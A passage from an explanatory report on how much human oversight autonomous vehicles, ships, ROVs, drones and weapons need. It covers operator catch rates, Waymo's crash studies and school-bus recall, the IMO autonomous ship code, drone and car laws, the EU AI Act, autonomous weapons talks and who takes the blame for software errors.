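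*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property in every case the mathematics covers. The proof for the previous section's speed limit near the steel is short. The distance h from the 1-metre boundary can shrink by at most 0.5h per second, so after t seconds it is at least h₀e^(−0.5t), where h₀ is the starting distance. This is always greater than zero, so the vehicle never reaches the boundary. The proof covers every starting distance outside the boundary and every joystick movement, which no number of tank tests could do. But it assumes that the sonar is accurate and that the thrusters can keep the vehicle within the speed limit, and both assumptions still need testing.

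Proofs about neural networks are harder. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs. A crack detector takes in hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and engineers cannot state its main requirement as a formula because nobody can define mathematically what every crack looks like. They can prove narrower properties, for example that a slight change in brightness will not alter the detector's answer for a given picture.

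### Counting the operator as a layer

Safety cases for remotely operated vehicles often count the operator as a layer of protection. If the software makes a dangerous error on 1 dive in 100 and the operator catches 90% of such errors, harm follows on 1 dive in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If the software errs on 1% of dives and the operator misses 10% of errors, multiplying the two gives harm on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of dives, or 1 in 1,000. This estimate is correct only if the operator catches 90% of the errors that the software actually makes. Murky water hides the steel from both the software and the operator. If all the software's errors happen in murky water, and the operator catches only half of them there, harm follows on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of dives, or 1 in 200. That is five times the estimate, with the same software error rate. If only some of the errors happen in murky water, harm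 is still more frequent than the estimate.

| Share of the software's errors that happen in murky water | Errors the operator misses | Harm follows on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 dive in 1,000 |
| A quarter | 20% | 1 dive in 500 |
| Half | 30% | 1 dive in 333 |
| All | 50% | 1 dive in 200 |

A developer who wants credit for the operator therefore has to measure the catch rate on real software errors. At one error per 100 dives, collecting 20 errors takes about 2,000 dives. Even then, if the operator catches 18 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A simulator can produce errors much faster, and the British project on supervising several ROVs has built one that could be used for this.

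Operators can also introduce errors, as a remote agent in Michigan did by giving a Waymo car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus. If the operator in the example harmfully overrules correct software on 1 dive in 1,000, the total rate of harmful errors doubles to about 1 dive in 500. A safety case that counts only the errors operators catch overstates how much they improve safety.

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues doubt that an operator can be a dependable safeguard for highly autonomous vessels. They argue that human control is meaningful only if the operator is substantially involved in the decisions and has the expertise to judge them. An operator under time pressure may approve whatever the software proposes, and automation bias affects even experts. Poor underwater communication links make each decision harder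 to follow. Requiring the software to wait for the operator would restore control, but it would also remove the speed that was the reason for using the software.

They conclude that some uses, possibly including weapons, should keep a person in charge of the decisions, with AI only supporting them. For less sensitive uses, they accept other safeguards if developers can clearly demonstrate safety, and they quote European guidelines that call for more testing when there is less human oversight. This principle is reasonable, but the 30,000 dives show how much testing it could require. A developer who removes the operator in the first example has to make up for a factor of ten with better software or another safeguard.

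### The record on the roads

Driverless cars have by far the largest public record, because Waymo's fleet had driven a reported 170 million autonomous miles by about June 2026 (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

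In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rate of the company's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers. They counted every crash above a given severity that involved a driverless Waymo car, whoever caused it, and divided by the miles driven. They calculated the human rates from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, adjusting for injury crashes that were never reported to the police. They excluded freeways because the service then ran on ordinary streets. Serious-injury crashes were 85% less frequent than expected from the human rate, but there were so few that the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from 39% to 99%.

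The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found a similar result when they compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. The cars had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. NPR also reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support Waymo's safety claim.

One criticism is that Waymo employees wrote or helped write the main studies, though the company publishes much of the crash data so others can repeat the calculations. Another is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whom a new vehicle should easily outperform. This weakens the result but does not overturn it, because if impaired drivers accounted for 30% of serious crashes and hardly any of the miles, excluding them would lower an 85% reduction to about 79%.

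Koopman and other critics also object that deaths are too rare to compare yet. RAND's arithmetic supports them, since 170 million miles is well short of the 275 million that even a fleet with no deaths would need for the comparison. The totals also combine many versions of the software, so the good record of earlier versions could mask a dangerous new one for months.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025, but these incidents did not appear in the crash comparisons because no car hit anyone. ROVs appear to have no comparable public record of dives and collisions.

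### Why an update reopens the case

A safety case describes a particular version of the software, so when developers change the software, they have to work out which evidence still applies. A new crack detector does not affect the proof of the speed limit, but it makes the old detection tests irrelevant. It could also send the ROV towards the steel more often, which would affect the claim about collisions even if the collision software stayed the same.

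If a safety claim took 30,000 dives to support, developers cannot repeat them all after each software update. Instead, they rerun old tests, compare the new software's output with the old software's on recorded data, and release the update to a few vehicles first. These methods catch large mistakes better than small ones. Completing the first 100 dives without a failure rules out only failure rates above 3%, which is 300 times the rate in the original claim.

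Recorded data have a further weakness when the update changes how the vehicle moves. A recording shows only what the camera saw on the old route, so testers can't use it to see what would have happened if the new software had turned left.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall appeared after an update to another part of the software. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,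 and moved out of the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Neither part would necessarily have looked faulty by itself. Keeping out of a bus's way is usually sensible, and the new predictions may have been better on average. STPA is designed to find problems like this, where a command such as "proceed" is unsafe only in a certain situation. But an analyst would still have had to connect the change in prediction with the feature that keeps the vehicle out of a bus's way.

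Waymo deployed the update widely in mid-September. The first event it later traced to the fault came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on too early. An Atlanta television station broadcast video of another car driving around a bus. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it installed the correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

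The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district said Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended" and asked the company to stop driving during the hours when children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend the service but agreed to a recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

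Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated. The filing linked 12 citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. By the time of the filing, Austin had counted 20 violations. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the twentieth citation came after Waymo said it had corrected the problem. The difference between the two counts suggests that some of the violations had other causes, which the correction might not have addressed.

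Waymo claimed on 5 December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Schools had been open for only about two weeks since 17 November, which was little time to test the claim. The newspaper put the earlier rate in Austin at 1.5 violations a week, which would mean about three in two weeks if nothing had changed. Even at that rate, there would be one or none about a fifth of the time by chance, so a single further citation was weak evidence either way.

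More violations followed, including the one in January 2026 after the remote agent's wrong answer. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a *recall query* (an inquiry into whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the regulator's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the correction. Engadget quotes NHTSA as saying it aims to find the causes of these later incidents.

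Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and wants to further discuss how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

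NHTSA has opened a query but has not concluded that the correction failed. The incident count alone cannot show whether it did. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is not public, and the period after the correction was much longer than the period before it. The faulty software was in wide use for about 9 weeks before 17 November, and schools were open for roughly 36 weeks between that date and the query. If NHTSA had counted 9 incidents before the correction and 11 after, the rate would have fallen from 1 incident a week to about 0.3, even though the count rose.

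Waymo's reply complicates this reading. If the violations, and not only the citations, stopped in March, the 11 later incidents all fell within about 15 school weeks. The rate in those weeks would have been 0.7 per week, a much smaller improvement from a correction that Waymo had described as sufficient. It would also suggest that something Waymo changed after the recall helped more than the recall did.

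The months without citations count in Waymo's favour. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and the old Austin rate would have produced 30 citations in that time. Chance could not explain a drop from 30 to none, though less frequent reporting could explain part of it. The most informative figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after each update. Waymo could calculate this from its cars' recordings but does not appear to have published it.

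Waymo had a similar experience with roadworks in 2026. It restricted freeway driving after its cars had trouble in construction zones, and decided on a recall on 8 June. According to NHTSA's record of that recall, Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then filed another recall, for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

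The two freeway faults may have different causes, as the school-bus violations apparently did. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a correction when it filed the recall. Until it has one, the safeguard is keeping the cars off freeways, which prevents them from entering closed lanes there.

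## What the rules require of the human in charge

In Waymo's recalls, the American regulator dealt with the company without needing to identify a person in charge of any particular car. Shipping law instead holds a person, the master, responsible. A master can lose a certificate or go to prison over an accident at sea, and under the 2026 ship code even a ship with nobody on board has a human master. Rules for drones, cars and weapons also differ in what they require the person in charge to be able to do, and in who is responsible when the software makes a mistake.

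### A master for every ship

IMO's MASS Code applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions if they fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the flag state (the country that registers the ship) considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes the code's target as large cargo ships that trade internationally. The code excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. It also excludes passenger ships, so it would not cover the imagined captain ashore with ten ferries.

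Under paragraph 8.7.3, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. The master may work on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. The navigation software may not use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it.

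If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. This rule makes sense for a crew, but taken literally it would also apply when a crewless ship has just rescued shipwreck survivors. Chapter 21 clearly allows for survivors on board without a crew, because it calls for a way for them to contact the remote centre. The binding version of the code will need clearer wording.

The code allows each ship only one master at a time but doesn't limit how many ships one master may have. A centre that operates several ships needs a staffing plan, which every flag state involved has to approve. After an emergency alarm, the master and dedicated operators should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. Flag states would have to check the plan for masters whose ships could have emergencies at the same time.

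Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that international rules set for seafarers, plus training in remote operation. Flag states may accept remote work in place of sea service when operators renew their certificates. This makes a career ashore practical, but an operator could keep a certificate for years without standing on a ship's bridge.

### How much time is ample

Paragraph 8.7.1 states that crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions and override it if necessary. Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control. Paragraph 16.5 adds that the override for navigation should be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.

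These provisions address much of what makes takeovers difficult, but they contain no numbers. Paragraph 8.7.2 sets a stricter expectation, that operators always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Every takeover carries some risk, so a flag state cannot apply that phrase literally.

Whether the operator has "ample time" depends on how early the software detects that it is in difficulty. Suppose two ships approach each other at a combined speed of 24 knots. If the software alerts the operator when they are 6 nautical miles apart, the operator has 15 minutes. If it detects the problem only at 1 nautical mile, the same operator with the same override has two and a half minutes, and the ship needs part of that time to turn. A learned component can also be wrong without detecting any problem. Ships tend to have minutes to spare, but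 an ROV close to a monopile does not.

The code is goal-based, so the company seeking approval proposes how to meet each goal, and the flag state accepts or rejects the proposal. The company must support its proposal with a risk assessment, and the code lists STPA, the method of looking for unsafe commands, among the methods the company may use. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but it also means one country could accept a takeover time that another would reject.

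### The link and the record

A master ashore can use the override only while the link works. Chapter 17 therefore calls for a link whose delay, data rate and reliability are adequate for safe operation, and which keeps its full capacity after any single failure. Two antennas on the same satellite network might not be enough, since the network can fail. When capacity drops, the most important messages should get through first. The ship should accept data only from authorised senders. If the link becomes too poor, the ship may have to enter a fallback state.

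An attacker might also take over the remote centre. A separate mechanism should then cut the centre off, and the ship should go into a fallback state unless someone elsewhere can take control. The master remains responsible for the ship throughout, but may be temporarily unable to act.

Under paragraph 9.10, data logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including what remote operators did and what the software decided. Companies should keep the logs for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The logs could show, for example, whether a master received a warning 15 minutes or two minutes before a collision.

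Thirty days is short for a fault that shows up only as a pattern. Waymo decided to release a correction 38 days after the first event it traced to its school-bus fault. A log may also record a neural network's inputs and decisions without showing why it made those decisions. The code calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making. Developers can achieve this for written rules but not yet for a large network.

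### The path to binding rules

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, and nearly all its provisions use the word "should". MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable for a mandatory version:

- in December 2026, IMO's safety committee sets up a working group to plan how countries will collect experience with the voluntary code;
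- in 2028, work begins on the mandatory code and the changes to SOLAS that it needs;
- by 1 July 2030, IMO adopts the mandatory code;
- on 1 January 2032, it enters into force.

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives the same dates. As of early December 2026, no results from that month's session appear to be public. Until 2032, a flag state can apply all or part of the code, or approve a ship under its own law.

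### Small boats and ROVs

Many wind farm vessels fall below the code's usual threshold of 500 gross tonnage, so national rules matter more. In the UK, the third edition of the Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated vessels under 24 metres long.

The international collision regulations cover vessels of every size on the high seas, and Rule 5 requires each one to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". The drafters had people on board in mind, and the rule does not specify whether a camera and a microphone connected to a control room on shore are enough.

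An ROV is generally not treated as a ship, so it has no master or flag state. The people who operate it come under workplace-safety law, offshore licence conditions and any standards in the customer's contract, such as Norway's NORSOK U-102 for ROV services. These rules mainly concern the employer's duties, the equipment and the crew's competence. They have no provisions on takeover as specific as the ship code's.

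The lighter treatment is partly justified, because a small ROV with no divers nearby is unlikely to kill anyone. Any damage it does to a foundation or power cable is mostly a matter for contracts, and offshore contracts commonly make each company bear its own losses, whoever was at fault. A wind farm's owner may therefore pay for steel that a contractor's ROV has damaged, so the owner has reason to ask about the contractor's software before the dive.

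### Drones out of sight

In the United States, the pilot of a small commercial drone needs a certificate and normally has to keep the drone in sight. Companies that want to fly further need individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108. By law, the final version was due within 16 months, by 7 December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House office that checks federal regulations had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. The FAA had not issued it as of 3 December.

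The FAA's proposed rule would move responsibility from a certified pilot towards the company. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who would oversee individual flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the FAA expects the drones to fly themselves and a coordinator to change a flight with simple commands rather than a joystick. The final rule could differ.

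The most contested part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) explains that pilots of crewed aircraft would by default have to give way to drones. The exceptions are pilots whose aircraft broadcast their position electronically, those taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and those flying in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

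That pilot may not be able to see a drone in time to avoid it. According to the FAA's advice on avoiding collisions, a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and change course. A light aircraft at 50 metres per second travels 625 metres in that time, and few people could spot a small drone from that distance. The duty to avoid a collision would then rest with the person least able to carry it out. The FAA reopened the consultation on this question in January 2026, and AVweb reports that Congress's audit agency later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

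European regulators start from the possible harm. For flights of medium risk, such as most flights out of the pilot's sight, a company can use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment):

1. The company describes the flight.
2. It works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
3. It may lower that class with safeguards such as a parachute.
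4. It rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
5. The two ratings together give an assurance level from I to VI.
6. The level determines how strictly the company has to prove its pilots' training, its procedures and the drone's reliability.

What a company has to prove about its pilots depends much more on who might get hurt than on how autonomous the drone is. In version 2.5 of the method, a drone 3 metres across that flies at up to 35 metres per second starts in ground risk class 3 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre, and in class 7 over a dense city. If crewed aircraft are rare in both places and the company adds no safeguards, the assurance level is II in the first case and VI in the second, even though the drone and its software are the same.

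### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Under the unusually strict definition in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot use an attentive supervisor to make up for weak software and still call the car self-driving. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

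The act divides responsibility among three parties. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car may need a human driver later in the journey, the person in the driving seat is its *user-in-charge*. That person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over within a set period after the car issues a warning. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government has planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

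An earlier British law makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay injured victims first, so they do not have to prove what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible for the fault.

Germany has separate rules for remote driving and for supervising a car that drives itself. Its remote-driving ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows a person at a control station to drive a car on public roads within an approved area, with a driver's legal duties. For cars that drive themselves, a 2021 law requires a *technical supervisor*, who can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or switch its driving system off. The supervisor need not watch continuously, because the car must be able to stop safely by itself. In both cases, the vehicle's owner is liable for injuries even if not at fault.

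In the United States, the federal regulator can demand recalls of unsafe vehicles, while the states decide who counts as the driver. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. Any traffic offence in the Austin school-bus case was therefore Waymo's, not that of the remote agent who gave the wrong answer. In California, police could not easily ticket a driverless car until July 2026, when a new law allowed them to send the company a notice of noncompliance.

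Holding the company responsible can also leave the original error unpunished. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report with the federal regulator about the San Francisco crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The fine was not for the pull-over manoeuvre that injured her.

### Vehicles under the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. These rules mostly do not apply directly to driverless cars and drones.

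Article 2 of the AI Act exempts products covered by the EU laws listed in Section B of the act's first annex. These include laws on motor vehicles, marine equipment, trains and civil aviation, including the design of many drones. When the European Commission writes further technical rules under these laws, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. A carmaker therefore follows vehicle law, which may gradually absorb the provisions on oversight.

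This avoids two sets of approvals for one car, but it causes delay and may leave gaps between sectors. The list does not mention ROVs by name. Whether an ROV's software counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification. The act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

### Judgment over the use of force

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may do this by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release the weapon, without having to approve each attack.

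Senior officials have to review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces may use them. A weapon should finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it should break off or request instructions from the operator. When the enemy is jamming the link, it can only break off.

The directive classifies the two uses of onboard guidance reported from Ukraine differently. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous and generally does not need the senior review. A Hornet that flies to an area and finds its own targets would be autonomous. The same airframe might do either, so the classification depends on its software and how people use it.

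The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the committee calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest. Since 2021, its published position has included limits on the targets, duration and area of an attack, and supervision that lets a person intervene in time. A weapon that complied with the American directive could still violate the committee's proposed rules, for example if it attacked people inside an area that a commander had chosen hours before.

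The Red Cross objects to weapons that search for their own targets mainly because the person who releases one does not know exactly what it will hit. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that the Red Cross compares these weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path once fired. A commander can reduce uncertainty about the target by choosing a small area with no civilians and a short time limit, which is why the Red Cross combines its bans with such restrictions.

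### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. At its 2021 conference, most members wanted to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. China was among 40 countries that had called for new law, but it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. The conference agreed to ten more days of talks.

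In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 countries supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation belongs to the campaign for a treaty, but it publishes the countries' statements so others can check the count.

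Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations at the next conference, in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members replaced it with "develop" (other reports give the new word as "elaborate"). The change matters because experts can develop a text that no state signs, whereas a mandate to negotiate would have committed the members to seeking an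 agreement between states.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and told reporters a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". Both descriptions are accurate, because the experts' task is now to produce an instrument rather than its elements, but the states that blocked a treaty in 2021 can block one again in 2028.

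Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. They may have enough votes, since Anews reports that 163 states, more than the convention has as members, backed an October 2026 UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and those most opposed include leading developers of the weapons. It could still influence them by making such weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

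### Who takes the blame

Critics object that the person named in many of these rules may be legally responsible but have little control in practice. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*. She argues that the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

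The usual example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly predicted that she would cross its path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their known tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

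The case only partly supports the critics. The driver had a working brake pedal and could have stopped the car. But Uber had designed a job that depended on a person watching reliable software for hours, and it faced no criminal charge for doing so.

Those who favour naming a responsible person worry that, without one, everyone could blame someone else. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap* in 2004. If a machine learns its behaviour, its developer may be unable to predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to control it, so blaming either seems unfair. Naming a person beforehand closes the gap. It also gives that person a personal reason to refuse to sail with software they do not trust.

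Some defenders of human control think that naming a person in charge is not enough. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that it must be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. A shore master who took control two minutes before a collision might not meet that standard.

| Rules | Person in charge | What the person must be able to do | Who answers for a software error |
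|---|---|---|---|
| Ship code | Master, on board or ashore | Understand, supervise and override the software | The master, for safe operation at all times |
| Proposed US drone rule | Operations supervisor and flight coordinator | Oversee flights through simple commands | Mainly the company |
| UK act, person in the driving seat | User-in-charge | Take over after a warning | The authorised company, until the warning period ends |
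| UK act, no user-in-charge | Staff of a licensed operator | Oversee the journey | The authorised company and the operator, each for its own duties |
| German remote driving | Remote driver | Drive the car | The owner, and the driver if at fault |
| Texas traffic law | Nobody in particular | No specific ability | The owner of the driving system |
| US weapons directive | Commander and operator | Exercise appropriate judgment | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, under existing military law |

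The ship code sets out conditions for real control, including ample time and an independent override. Paragraph 10.5 also requires software to be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, so those companies may have to answer as well as the master. But the code does not make the master's responsibility depend on whether the conditions for control are met. If the software gives two and a half minutes' warning when the operator needed ten, the ship has failed to meet paragraph 8.7.4, but the master is still responsible under paragraph 14.2.1.10. A court applying national law would have to decide how far the short warning excuses the master, whose best evidence would be the ship's log.

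Ship masters have reason to be nervous about relying on courts. In December 2007, a drifting crane barge hit the anchored tanker *Hebei Spirit* off South Korea. A court sentenced the tanker's master to prison for his part in the oil spill, and he served several weeks before his release. The country's supreme court later overturned the sentence. Autonomous software was not involved, but such software would add another cause of accidents that future masters had not chosen.

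A shipowner is normally liable for damage caused by its master's negligence, so the master mostly risks prosecution and the loss of a certificate. In the EU, a revised product liability law treats software as a product. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, people injured by defective software can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. A victim may therefore receive compensation even if no one blames the operator.

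The British act handles the moment of takeover better than the ship code does. The company stays responsible for the driving until the car has given a warning and a fixed period has passed. Responsibility then moves to the person in the seat. The mandatory ship code could similarly make the master answerable for how a function performs only after a handover with enough time and information. The master would still answer for their own decisions, such as sailing into a storm outside the ship's limits.

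Texas avoids the crumple zone because the company's traffic tickets cannot go to a remote agent, but its law also gives no individual the duty or authority to take unsafe cars off the road. The British act partly deals with this weakness. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information about its cars or gives false information, and the individual it has nominated to answer for that information can be liable too. That person is further from the controls and has months, rather than seconds, to find out whether the software is safe.
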